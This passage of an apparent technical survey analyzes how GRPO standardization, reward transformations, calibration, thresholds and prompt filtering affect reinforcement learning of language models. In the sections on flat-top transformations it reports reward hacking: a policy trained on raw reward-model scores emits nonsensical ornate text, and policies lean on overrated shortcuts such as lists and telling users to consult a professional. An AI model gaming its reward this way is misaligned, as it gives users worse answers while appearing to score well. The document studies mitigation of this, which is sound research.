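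Razin and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt in both their RLOO and GRPO experiments. The size of the score differences therefore had almost no direct effect on the GRPO updates. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the reward model with the lowest variance of the four they compared produced the largest rise in ground truth reward. For a fine-tuned Llama model of similar size, all four reward models gave nearly the same rise, between 0.274 and 0.290. With both policies, the reward model with the highest variance still showed the largest rise in its own score. But a reward model that spreads its scores widely will register a larger rise for the same change in the policy, so this doesn't show that it taught faster.

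Another limit is error in the reward model. Suppose each of the five responses stands for many texts with slightly different wording, and the wording shifts the score at random. If these shifts have a standard deviation of 0.02, P puts two neighboring responses such as A and B in the wrong order about 24 percent of the time. Q almost never misorders responses, because its smallest gap is 0.1. Standardization enlarges P's errors along with its real differences. After standardization, P remains the faster teacher as long as the standard deviation of the shifts is below about 0.06. Above that, Q is faster again, even though P's average scores still rank the responses perfectly.

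If all the scores in a group are identical, normalizing has no differences to enlarge. Implementations add a small number $\varepsilon$ to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero in that case. $\varepsilon$ should be much smaller than the standard deviations that matter. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 would be harmless for Q but would cancel most of the benefit for P.

### The objective behind GRPO with 0/1 rewards

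With verifiable rewards, group standardization changes what training maximizes. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. The reward variance is $p(1-p)$, and the gradient of the expected reward is $\nabla p$. In a large group, GRPO therefore follows

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Averaged over prompts, the objective is no longer the success rate but the average of this transformed success rate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this and the corresponding objectives for other methods. The weights below show how much each objective values a small gain in $p$.

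| Method | Objective for one prompt | Weight at $p = 0.01$ | Weight at $p = 0.5$ | Weight at $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divide by standard deviation | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Divide by variance | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 101 | 4 | 101 |
| Imitate only the correct responses | $\log p$ | 100 | 2 | 1 |

For a single prompt, the choice of objective doesn't affect the goal, since every objective in the table is highest at $p = 1$. The choice matters when prompts compete for the same parameters. Under GRPO's objective, a gain of 1 percentage point on a prompt that the policy solves 1 percent of the time offsets a loss of up to 5 points on a prompt that it solves 50 percent of the time. A 1-point gain on a prompt that it already solves 99 percent of the time counts just as much, which is harder to justify.

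Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to $p$ itself. They expect the best choice to depend on the task, much as the choice of loss function does in classification. They also note that a model flexible enough to solve every prompt would reach the same solution under all of them, so the objectives differ in the path training takes and in the result when the model can't solve every prompt.

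Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can change the training path a lot. For the policy with one logit, gradient flow takes 108 units of time to go from a success rate of 1 percent to 50 percent without the division and about 20 with it. Starting from 1 in 10,000, the times are about 10,000 and 200. For a small starting success rate $p$, the time grows like $1/p$ without the division but only like $1/\sqrt{p}$ with it.

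So the division helps with rare successes, but it doesn't remove the problem as it did for P. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show why with an exact formula. If $k$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct, GRPO's update for that prompt is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-\big)$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the correct responses, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the average over the wrong ones. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would be squared if GRPO didn't divide by it. On 0/1 rewards, GRPO's update therefore still shrinks with the standard deviation, but less steeply.

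### How strongly real groups are reweighted

The weights in the table assume large groups. With the common group size of eight, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33, which occurs when exactly one response is correct or exactly one is wrong. Dividing by it multiplies the advantages by 3.02, compared with 2 for an evenly split group. GRPO with eight responses can therefore weight a very hard prompt at most about 1.5 times as heavily as a medium one. The large-group formula would give a ratio of 5 at a success rate of 1 percent, and more for harder prompts.

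Small groups also weaken the update. Bay and Yearick calculate that at a success rate of 5 percent, groups of eight responses produce on average 54 percent of the large-group gradient, mainly because many groups contain no correct response. Reaching 95 percent would take groups of 69. At a success rate of 50 percent, groups of eight produce 93 percent of the large-group gradient.

In calculations for Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 math problems with measured success rates, very easy and very hard problems contribute 13.9 percent of the gradient without standardization and 24.7 percent with it. Problems of medium difficulty still contribute most of the gradient.

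### The case for removing the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this reweighting a "question-level difficulty bias". They note that reinforcement learning usually normalizes advantages over a whole batch, which treats all prompts alike, while GRPO gives extra weight to prompts that are nearly always or nearly never solved. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), only subtracts the group's average reward. This gives the same advantage as RLOO up to a constant factor, so the results on low variance fully apply to Dr. GRPO.

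*Reinforcement Learning*, a survey first released in 2024, also warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make gradients unstable. This danger is limited, because in a group of eight no standardized advantage can exceed $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, however close the scores are. A more likely problem is that an answer gets an advantage this large without being better than the others. If a checker wrongly accepts one of eight wrong answers, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 2.65, compared with 0.875 under Dr. GRPO. With a learned reward model, dividing by the standard deviation likewise magnifies tiny, meaningless score differences.

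Liu and colleagues' experiments don't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length, which penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones, and Dr. GRPO removes both divisions. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on math problems, Dr. GRPO led to much shorter wrong answers than GRPO while maintaining reasoning performance. Removing the division by length is the more natural explanation for the shorter answers.

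### The reply, and measurements with and without it

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards as a way to choose a suitable step size for each prompt. A gradient step is safe only if the gradient changes little during the step, so steps can be longer for prompts with lower curvature. For a simplified policy with fixed features and one correct response per prompt, they prove that the curvature at any point is at most proportional to the reward variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct response. Over a whole step, they prove a weaker bound, proportional to the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes steps longer for prompts where this bound is lower.

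The guarantee of faster convergence requires the average standard deviation within prompts to stay below 0.4, which isn't demanding when the maximum is 0.5. It also assumes that the gradients of different prompts are perpendicular, so that helping one prompt never hurts another. This assumption excludes the competition between prompts that makes the difficulty bias a concern. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gradients were nearly perpendicular at first but became less so during training.

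Their experiments isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. They compared dividing by each group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's, and not dividing at all. All three used eight responses per prompt and the same optimizer, AdamW, a variant of Adam.

With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school math problems, all the methods performed alike for the first 100 steps. By step 300, group standardization led the version without division by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones. The gap then narrowed but didn't close. With the 7-billion-parameter model on harder problems, group standardization also led on a held-out test, though in a single run. On a training set that the larger model had mostly solved already, the three methods' final results differed by no more than the normal variation between runs.

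Ge and colleagues attribute this pattern to how much the prompts differ. If most groups have identical rewards and the rest have similar success rates, dividing by each group's standard deviation is almost the same as dividing by a constant. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the fact that Adam largely cancels constant rescaling of the gradient. But the evidence covers only math problems and one family of models, so it supports keeping the division for a mixed set of unsolved prompts, not for all prompt sets.

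Bay and Yearick found a similar advantage in a simulation of 6,000 prompts. GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. However, each prompt had its own single parameter, so giving hard prompts extra weight couldn't hurt performance on the others.

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured the effect of dividing by the standard deviation on prompts labeled "unlearnable". Among groups of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer, the average multiplier was 2.84 for these prompts and 2.43 for easy ones, a difference of 17 percent. The number of usable groups differed far more, with the supposedly unlearnable prompts contributing to an average of 2.14 training steps per run, compared with 5.26 for the easy prompts. On every other step where the supposedly unlearnable prompts came up, all eight responses received the same reward, so the division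 could not help.

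## How nonlinear transformations change speed without changing the ranking

In the five-response example, reward model P's scores are a strictly increasing function of the ground truth reward, steep between −1 and −0.6 and almost flat above that. P therefore ranks the five responses in the same order as the ground truth reward, but the policy improves about 22 times more slowly on the first step. The ground truth reward rises by $0.0014\,\eta$ when the policy trains on P and by $0.030\,\eta$ when it trains on the ground truth reward itself. Developers often apply functions of this shape on purpose, because a flat top limits what a policy can gain by exploiting the reward model.

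### What stays the same and what changes

If $f$ is strictly increasing, $f(a) > f(b)$ exactly when $a > b$. Every pair of responses keeps its order, so accuracy is the same on any set of pairs. Best-of-N, which samples $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest score, also returns the same response as before.

Reward variance depends on the gaps between scores, and $f$ changes those. When the likely responses to a prompt all score close to some value $m$, the function multiplies each gap by roughly its slope at $m$:

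$$\mathrm{STD}[f(r)] \approx f'(m)\,\mathrm{STD}[r]$$

The gradient for a prompt scales with the slope of the transformation around that prompt's scores. Linear scaling has the same slope everywhere, so it changes every prompt's gradient by the same factor. The slope of a nonlinear function varies with the score, so some prompts gain weight in the update at the expense of others.

The transformation also changes where training ends, because $f(r)$ replaces $r$ in the KL-penalized optimum, which becomes proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{f(r(x,y))/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the optimal policy for the ground truth reward answers A more than 99.99 percent of the time, while the optimal policy for P does so 18 percent of the time.

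### Where sigmoid and log-sigmoid are flat

The sigmoid is the logistic function $\sigma$ from the Bradley-Terry model, and the log-sigmoid is its logarithm. The table shows how each changes a gap of one point.

| Scores of two responses | After sigmoid | Gap | After log-sigmoid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 and −4 | 0.007 and 0.018 | 0.011 | −5.007 and −4.018 | 0.989 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.500 and 0.731 | 0.231 | −0.693 and −0.313 | 0.380 |
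| 5 and 6 | 0.993 and 0.998 | 0.004 | −0.007 and −0.002 | 0.004 |

The sigmoid is flat at both ends, so a prompt loses most of its gradient if its likely responses all score far above zero or all score far below it. The second case is where the policy most needs to improve. The log-sigmoid is flat only at the top, so prompts with uniformly poor responses keep almost their full gradient.

A prompt with both good and bad responses keeps a gradient under either function. If three responses score 6, 5 and −5, the sigmoid leaves a gap of almost 1 between the bad response and the two good ones. The policy still learns to avoid the bad response, but it hardly learns which good one is better.

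Neither function can raise the variance of a low-variance prompt. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so it reduces every prompt's reward variance at least 16-fold. The log-sigmoid's slope is always below 1, so it also reduces the variance. These reductions differ between prompts, so they can matter even with Adam, which is little affected by a reduction that is equal for all prompts.

Both functions also need a meaningful zero point, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't supply. Scores of 5 and 6 imply the same preference as scores of 0 and 1, but after the sigmoid, the gap between 5 and 6 is about 55 times smaller than the gap between 0 and 1. The usual solution is to subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt before applying the function.

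### Log-sigmoid relative to a good response

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive the log-sigmoid from a goal for the trained policy. They call a response good if people would prefer it to the reference response. The goal is a policy that multiplies each response's starting probability by the probability that the response is good, raised to the power $1/\lambda$. Matching this to the optimum above gives

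$$f(r) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, training on raw scores multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by 10. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 1.01. A learned reward model probably can't reliably distinguish two such responses, so the smaller factor is safer.

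In their experiments, the reference score for helpfulness was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores for the prompt, and for harmlessness it was the score of a stock refusal. They trained a small PaLM 2 model using PPO and a reward model with 220 million parameters. At every KL distance from the starting policy, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward, according to both a larger reward model and a PaLM 2 judge. Policies trained on the transformed reward produced fewer responses with very low or very high scores. They also relied less on two shortcuts that the reward models overrated, formatting answers as lists and telling the user to consult a professional.

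Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the gradient. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference score gave worse results than the raw reward.

The logarithm also helps when a developer adds two rewards. Suppose one response has a 90 percent chance of being good on helpfulness and a 90 percent chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45 and 99 percent. Their raw scores have the same total, so the second response's excellent harmlessness makes up for its mediocre helpfulness. If the two judgments are independent, the sum of the log-sigmoids is the log-probability of being good on both. With $\lambda = 1$, this sum favors the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

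### Sigmoid relative to a reference response

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead use $\sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$, averaged over reference responses from the starting model. The result lies between 0 and 1 and equals the Bradley-Terry probability that the new response beats the reference. They used ten references per prompt, though one worked about as well.

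They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass over about 33,000 UltraFeedback examples and compared it with the starting model on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0. The win rates below are adjusted for response length, and 50 percent means no change.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one running standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Standardized with the running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
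| Log-sigmoid relative to the 85th percentile | 47.6% |
| Rescaled to 0–1 with the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid relative to reference responses | 70.8% |

Training on raw scores ruined the model. When asked for slides on computer chips in aerospace, it strung together ornate technical words that made no sense. Clipping probably failed because the running mean rises with the policy's scores, which raises the ceiling. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling on the reward did reduce reward hacking.

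These results are weaker evidence than they seem that the sigmoid's shape helps. Rescaling scores to 0–1 did nearly as well, although it is linear at any given moment. As the range of scores widens, rescaling shrinks the reward relative to the KL penalty, which may explain much of its success. All the methods used the same small KL coefficient, 0.005, and raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 on raw scores also improved the win rate. Wang and colleagues' comparison at equal KL distance is a fairer test of shape, and the log-sigmoid did well in it.

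Fu and colleagues provide better evidence that shape matters by shifting a sigmoid to the right. Its slope is about 0.0004 where training starts, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary sigmoid, and peaks where a response scores 3 points above the reference. It therefore gives the least weight to ordinary responses and the most to those that already score suspiciously high. With this function, the win rate rose more slowly at first, and reward hacking followed later.

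Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid barely improves the best checkpoint (saved version) of a run. Its advantage is that the policy stays good for longer, so the choice of when to stop matters less.

The effect was also smaller with GRPO. For Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw scores and ended near 0.62 with the sigmoid. The proxy reward kept rising in both cases. For Qwen3-4B, raw scores did slightly better than the sigmoid, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues suggest that the sigmoid mainly stabilizes the network PPO uses to predict average rewards, and GRPO has no such network.

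Group standardization can undo a transformation's effect on speed. When a group's scores lie close together, dividing by their standard deviation cancels the transformation's slope, $f'(m)$. This restores the full gradient for a prompt whose responses all score 5 or 6 points above the reference, along with any reward hacking that comes with it. In a group of two, a strictly increasing transformation has no effect because only the order of the scores matters.

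### Replacing scores with ranks

Sigmoid and log-sigmoid leave the variance different for every prompt. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, make it equal at the start of training by replacing each score with a rank:

$$C(x,y) = \Pr_{z \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(x,z) < r(x,y)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr_{z \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(x,z) = r(x,y)\big]$$

This calibrated reward is the share of the starting policy's responses that score lower than $y$, with ties counting half. A response at the median gets 0.5 whatever its raw score.

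If scores are continuous, ties have probability zero. For any $u$ between 0 and 1, a response from the starting policy has $C \le u$ exactly when it falls in the bottom share $u$ of responses, which happens with probability $u$. The calibrated reward is therefore uniform between 0 and 1, as *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) also shows for its own version. Its mean is 1/2, and its variance is

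$$\int_0^1 u^2\,du - \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{12}$$

At the start of training, the variance of the ranks is the same for every prompt and every reward model, and the standard deviation is about 0.29. The variance then falls because the ranks are always relative to the starting policy, so they bunch up near 1 as training makes good responses more common. At the optimum with $\lambda = 0.1$, the average rank is 0.90 and the variance is about 0.01.

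Converting rewards to ranks discards the gaps between them, which sometimes contain useful information. In the five-response example, calibration gives both P and Q a variance of 0.075, slightly less than 1/12 because there are few responses and each one ties with itself. The table shows the first-step change in ground truth reward.

| Reward model | Raw scores | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| P | $+0.0014\,\eta$ | $+0.021\,\eta$ |
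| Q | $+0.0074\,\eta$ | $-0.010\,\eta$ |

P now trains the policy 15 times as fast. Q becomes harmful because A's lead over D shrinks from one point to 0.15, which no longer makes up for the wrong order of B, C and D. Calibration is a good choice if the reward model's ranking is more reliable than the gaps between its rewards, but not if the model scores excellent responses correctly and misranks ordinary ones.

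Balashankar and colleagues estimated ranks from 100 responses per prompt, sampled once before training. By their error bound, all the estimated ranks for a prompt are within 0.14 of the true ranks with 95 percent probability. They trained PaLM 2 models with PPO. At a given KL distance, calibration gave higher win rates on helpfulness and harmlessness than the existing methods they tested, and about equal win rates on summarization.

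A second function can then shift the weight to any part of the ranking. If a developer plans to use Best-of-4 after training, only the best of four responses reaches the user, so training should favor a policy that sometimes produces excellent responses. Balashankar and colleagues use $e^{10u}$, where $u$ is the rank. The step from 0.9 to 1 then counts about 8,000 times as much as the step from 0 to 0.1, whereas the log-sigmoid gives more weight to steps at the low end. Best-of-4 win rates were up to 3 percent higher on helpfulness and 8 percent higher on summarization than with the best alternative.

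### Clipping, and turning scores into pass or fail

Clipping and pass/fail thresholds never reverse the order of two responses, but they create ties, so they don't fully preserve the ranking. Accuracy falls when tied responses have different ground-truth rewards, and Best-of-N has to choose among the tied responses at random. If all the likely responses to a prompt score above a ceiling, or all fall on the same side of a threshold, the gradient from the reward is exactly zero.

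There is nevertheless a theoretical case for pass/fail rewards. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, ask which training reward between 0 and $B$ leads to the highest ground truth reward at the KL-penalized optimum. Differentiating the expected ground truth reward at that optimum with respect to one response's training reward gives

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_{\mathrm{G}}]}{\partial\, r(x,y)} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_{\mathrm{G}}]\big)$$

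Raising a response's reward helps if the response is better than average and hurts if it is worse, so every better-than-average response should get $B$ and every worse one should get 0. The threshold is the trained policy's average, which is higher than the starting policy's.

Suppose the starting policy gives a response worth 1 with probability 0.9 and a response worth 2 with probability 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, training on the true values yields an average true value of 1.23. Training on rewards of 0 and 3 instead yields 1.69, because the larger gap outweighs the starting policy's bias toward the worse response.

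A hard threshold makes the reward jump at one score, so Wang and colleagues (2026) replace it with a steep sigmoid centered on the threshold. They tested the sigmoid with two methods that steer a model's choice of tokens while it writes. With Qwen3-8B, average reward rose from 3.26 to 3.40 under one method and from 3.10 to 3.37 under the other. Capping the rewards instead gave 3.29 and 2.96, which they attribute to lost distinctions among good responses. These experiments didn't update the policy, so they provide evidence about the optimum but not about how fast training reaches it.

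The policy learns quickly only if some of its responses pass the threshold and others fail. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to estimate a preference vector, with a reward of 1 if the estimate was similar enough to the true vector. PPO scored 55.33 with a similarity threshold of 0.85, 33.67 with 0.90 and 4.33 with 0.95. The score fell because passes became too rare to learn from, though part of the decline may reflect stricter grading if the score used the same threshold as the reward. Thresholds below 0.80 also failed, because nearly every response passed.

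### Gaps that carry information and gaps that don't

Whether to keep the gaps between passing responses depends on what causes them. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared policies trained to draw a box around an object in a photograph. Two received pass/fail rewards, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 for overlap with the correct box, and a third was trained on the exact overlap using a related algorithm. For all three, about 78 percent of boxes had an overlap of at least 0.5. But a pass/fail reward doesn't increase when a passing box improves, so each pass/fail policy fell behind at standards stricter than its own threshold, and sampling more responses didn't help.

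The gaps between a learned reward model's scores can be much less meaningful. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct answers, but a popular reward model scores them −1.3 and −19.3. Jack Sock, an incorrect answer, scores −18.8, slightly higher than Farah. Training on these scores teaches the policy to name famous players. The paper argues, in reply to Razin and colleagues, that variance helps only when it comes from responses of different quality.

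We can calculate how much of the variance is useful in their simplest model. Good responses score $s$ points above bad ones on average, and irrelevant features shift each score by up to $s/2$ in either direction, with all shifts equally likely, so every good response still outscores every bad one. The shifts have a variance of $s^2/12$, and the difference in quality adds $s^2\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of good responses. The shifts therefore account for 25 percent of the total variance at $p = 0.5$ and 89 percent at $p = 0.01$.

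A threshold halfway between good and bad removes all of the irrelevant variance. But at $p = 0.01$, all eight responses in a group are bad 92 percent of the time, and the thresholded reward then gives no gradient. The raw scores would give those groups a gradient, but it would only reinforce the irrelevant features.

Nobody knows the right threshold for a real reward model. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate how uncertain each score is by running the reward model several times with random parts of the network switched off. They then cluster responses whose scores are too close to distinguish and give every response in a cluster the same reward. When they trained policies with popular reward models, clustering was never significantly worse than raw scores on instruction following and math, and it was often much better. On a benchmark of prompts with several correct answers, clustering reduced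 false distinctions between correct answers but was somewhat worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

### The price of a flat top

Suppose a policy has only two likely responses to a prompt, scoring 5 and 6 points above the reference. Applying a sigmoid to these scores shrinks the gap between them from 1 to 0.0042. Under gradient flow with a tabular policy and no KL penalty, the policy then takes 237 times as long to switch from the lower-scoring response to the higher-scoring one. This delays an improvement if the higher-scoring response really is better, or a mistake if the reward model is wrong.

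A flat top helps where the reward model's high scores are unreliable. In their setting, Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted chance of beating the reference matched a judge's verdicts fairly well up to about 0.8 and poorly beyond that. A chance of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points, where the sigmoid still has 64 percent of its maximum slope. The sigmoid therefore keeps increasing the reward well into the unreliable range, and a developer who wants to prevent reward hacking would need a function that levels off sooner. With an exact reward, such as the overlap of two boxes, that function would only slow learning, because there would be no unreliable high scores to guard against.

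## What to do when every sampled response gets the same score

A pass/fail check gives the policy gradient nothing to work with when all the sampled responses to a prompt pass, or when all of them fail. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the reward variance $p(1-p)$ peaks at 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero at both ends. A training algorithm doesn't observe this variance directly. It observes the rewards of the $G$ responses it samples. Aphale and Liu's formula for groups of eight extends to any group size: a group is uniform, with the same reward for every response, with probability

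$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | Reward variance | Uniform groups, $G = 8$ | Uniform groups, $G = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% | about 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 17% | about 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 66% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 92% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 99% | 94% |

The figures for a success rate of 0.95 are the same as for 0.05, and so on.

Uniform groups make up a large share of real training runs. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a GRPO run on the MATH dataset with eight responses per prompt. The rewards had zero variance in 59 percent of the 16,882 recorded steps, and the share rose from 54 percent early in the run to 62 percent late. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes training two models to call external tools. Only about 20 percent of prompts produced any difference in reward,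 even though the researchers had already removed prompts that were too easy or too hard from one model's data.

A uniform group isn't always a loss. At $p = 0.05$, two thirds of groups of eight show a variance of zero, but the rest show at least 0.109, more than twice the true value. With RLOO, the average update over all these groups is still exactly the policy gradient. The signal arrives in fewer and larger pieces, so the update is noisier but not smaller on average. (GRPO does lose some of the gradient, because it divides by the group's standard deviation.)

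### Zero variance in the sample and in the policy

Eight failures in a row are weak evidence that a prompt is hopeless, because they happen at least 5 percent of the time for any success rate up to 31 percent. By the same 5 percent threshold, 512 failures in a row put the success rate below about 0.6 percent. A softmax policy gives every response some probability, so the true variance is never zero if a correct response exists and fits within the length limit. But the prompt is useful in practice only if training will sample a correct response in a reasonable number of attempts.

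*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tests GRPO on problems where the sampled responses are all correct or all wrong. The researchers sampled 512 responses per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and selected 190 such problems from MATH. When they trained on these problems alone, the advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the update. That term can only hold the policy near its starting point, so in an ordinary batch these prompts slow the model's learning from the others. The effect is weak at the KL coefficient of 0.001 used in these experiments.

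The same researchers also trained the model on single problems, including ten that it had failed eight times out of eight. Seven of the ten began training with an average reward of 0.00. Three of those seven stayed at 0.00, but the other four rose to 0.98 or 0.99, so their reward variance had only looked like zero. If each batch held 128 copies of the problem, as the default settings suggest, each step sampled 1,024 responses, and a success rate of one in 1,000 would produce at least one correct response in about 64 percent of steps.

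### Resampling until the batch is full

*Dynamic sampling* removes uniform groups after generation and replaces them. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced it, samples 16 responses to each prompt and drops every prompt whose responses are all correct or all wrong. It repeats this with new prompts until the batch holds 512 prompts with mixed results, and then updates the policy.

Dynamic sampling was the last of five changes that the developers added to GRPO one after another. It raised the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 42 to 50, the largest gain of the five. The order may have affected the size of each gain, since each change was added on top of the earlier ones.

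Dynamic sampling needs more prompts to fill a batch when more groups are uniform. At Yu and colleagues' figure of 59 percent, it needs about 2.4 times as many, and at 80 percent it needs five times as many. *DAPO* argues that this need not slow training, because a synchronized system already spends most of its generation time waiting for the few longest responses. But Liu and colleagues found that dynamic sampling significantly increased training time in their tool-calling runs.

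In expectation, dynamic sampling doesn't change the direction of the update. A uniform group contributes only its KL term, so removing it doesn't change the relative weights of the other groups. The refilled batch gives a larger and less noisy estimate of the same gradient. A fair test would therefore compare dynamic sampling with ordinary GRPO on a batch two to five times as large, rather than with GRPO at the same number of steps.

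*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports a less favorable result for dynamic sampling. Accuracy peaked around step 75, and after that the run with dynamic sampling improved less than the run without it. The paper attributes this to filtering, which it says can remove the correct responses and leave only inferior ones to compare. This is hard to reconcile with the procedure, which drops whole groups and never changes the comparison within a group. A larger effective step size or ordinary variation between runs seems at least as likely.

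### Skipping prompts before sampling

Predicting which groups of responses will all get the same score saves the compute needed to generate them. GRESO, as Yu and colleagues describe it, predicts this from how a prompt's rewards have changed during training and skips prompts that look uninformative.

Liu and colleagues use a simpler rule for tool-calling. They skip a prompt if all its responses were correct in the previous one or two epochs. The rule works because a prompt with only correct responses in one epoch usually has only correct responses in the next. For most of training, the chance of this was above 80 percent for single-turn tasks and above 90 percent for multi-turn tasks.

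The rule is cautious in that it never skips a prompt just because all its responses failed. The policy has little left to learn from prompts it has solved, but it still needs to improve on the failed ones, and these may start to produce groups with mixed scores as it learns from other prompts.

### Choosing prompts of middling difficulty

Selection can go further and favor the prompts with the highest reward variance. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, sample 16 responses per prompt and keep the prompt only if its success rate falls between two thresholds, such as 20 and 80 percent. They keep sampling until the batch is full. Because they measure difficulty again each time a prompt comes up, a prompt rejected at one step can be kept at a later one.

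In the reported results, balanced thresholds raised the average over five math benchmarks by 4.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with plain GRPO. The filtered runs overtook plain GRPO with less than half as many updates. The smaller model's 10-point gain on AIME amounts to only three more problems solved, because each problem is worth about 3.3 points.

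Their theoretical argument is weaker than their results. They claim that the KL divergence from the starting policy to the KL-penalized optimum is at least

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{2\lambda^2}$$

which is largest at $p = 0.5$. The exact divergence for 0/1 rewards is $\log(1-p+p\,e^{1/\lambda}) - p/\lambda$, and their expression approximates it well only when $\lambda$ is large. At $p = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the divergence is 0.120, already below the claimed minimum of 0.125. At $\lambda = 0.05$, it is 9.3 against a claimed minimum of 50, and it is largest at $p = 0.05$. The policy has furthest to move on hard prompts, not on middling ones.

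The better argument for training on prompts of middling difficulty is that the policy improves fastest on them. For a policy with one adjustable logit and success rate $p$, the gradient of $p$ with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$, so each step raises the success rate most at $p = 0.5$. At that rate, eight sampled responses almost never all get the same score.

The simplest way to find the best prompts is to sample responses to a large pool and discard most of the prompts, but this can take a lot of compute. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) describes a procedure that keeps a running estimate of each prompt's reward variance, picks a promising prompt, draws two more responses to it, updates the estimate and repeats. The resulting batches had nearly as much variance as those from the simple method but took a quarter of the samples, no more than choosing prompts at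 random.

### Whether filtering discards the hardest problems

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes dynamic sampling for discarding hard prompts. When the group size is fixed, the responses to a prompt with a low success rate will usually all get the same score, so the filter will remove the prompt. The paper concludes that this biases training toward prompts of medium difficulty.

The bias is real, but dynamic sampling doesn't cause it, since ordinary GRPO also learns nothing from groups with identical scores. The objection is stronger against difficulty thresholds, which discard groups that do carry a gradient. With 16 responses and a lower threshold of 20 percent, a prompt needs at least four correct responses to stay in the batch. If the policy solves the prompt 5 percent of the time, a group has both correct and incorrect responses 56 percent of the time but passes the threshold only 0.7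 percent of the time. The threshold therefore discards nearly 99 percent of the groups the policy could have learned from on that prompt.

*Reinforce-Ada* instead samples more responses to harder prompts. According to Liu and colleagues, this kind of allocation reduces the number of training steps but makes each step slower. It is also limited by how many samples very hard prompts need. An algorithm needs about 60 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of at least one correct response when the success rate is 5 percent, and about 3,000 when it is 0.1 percent.

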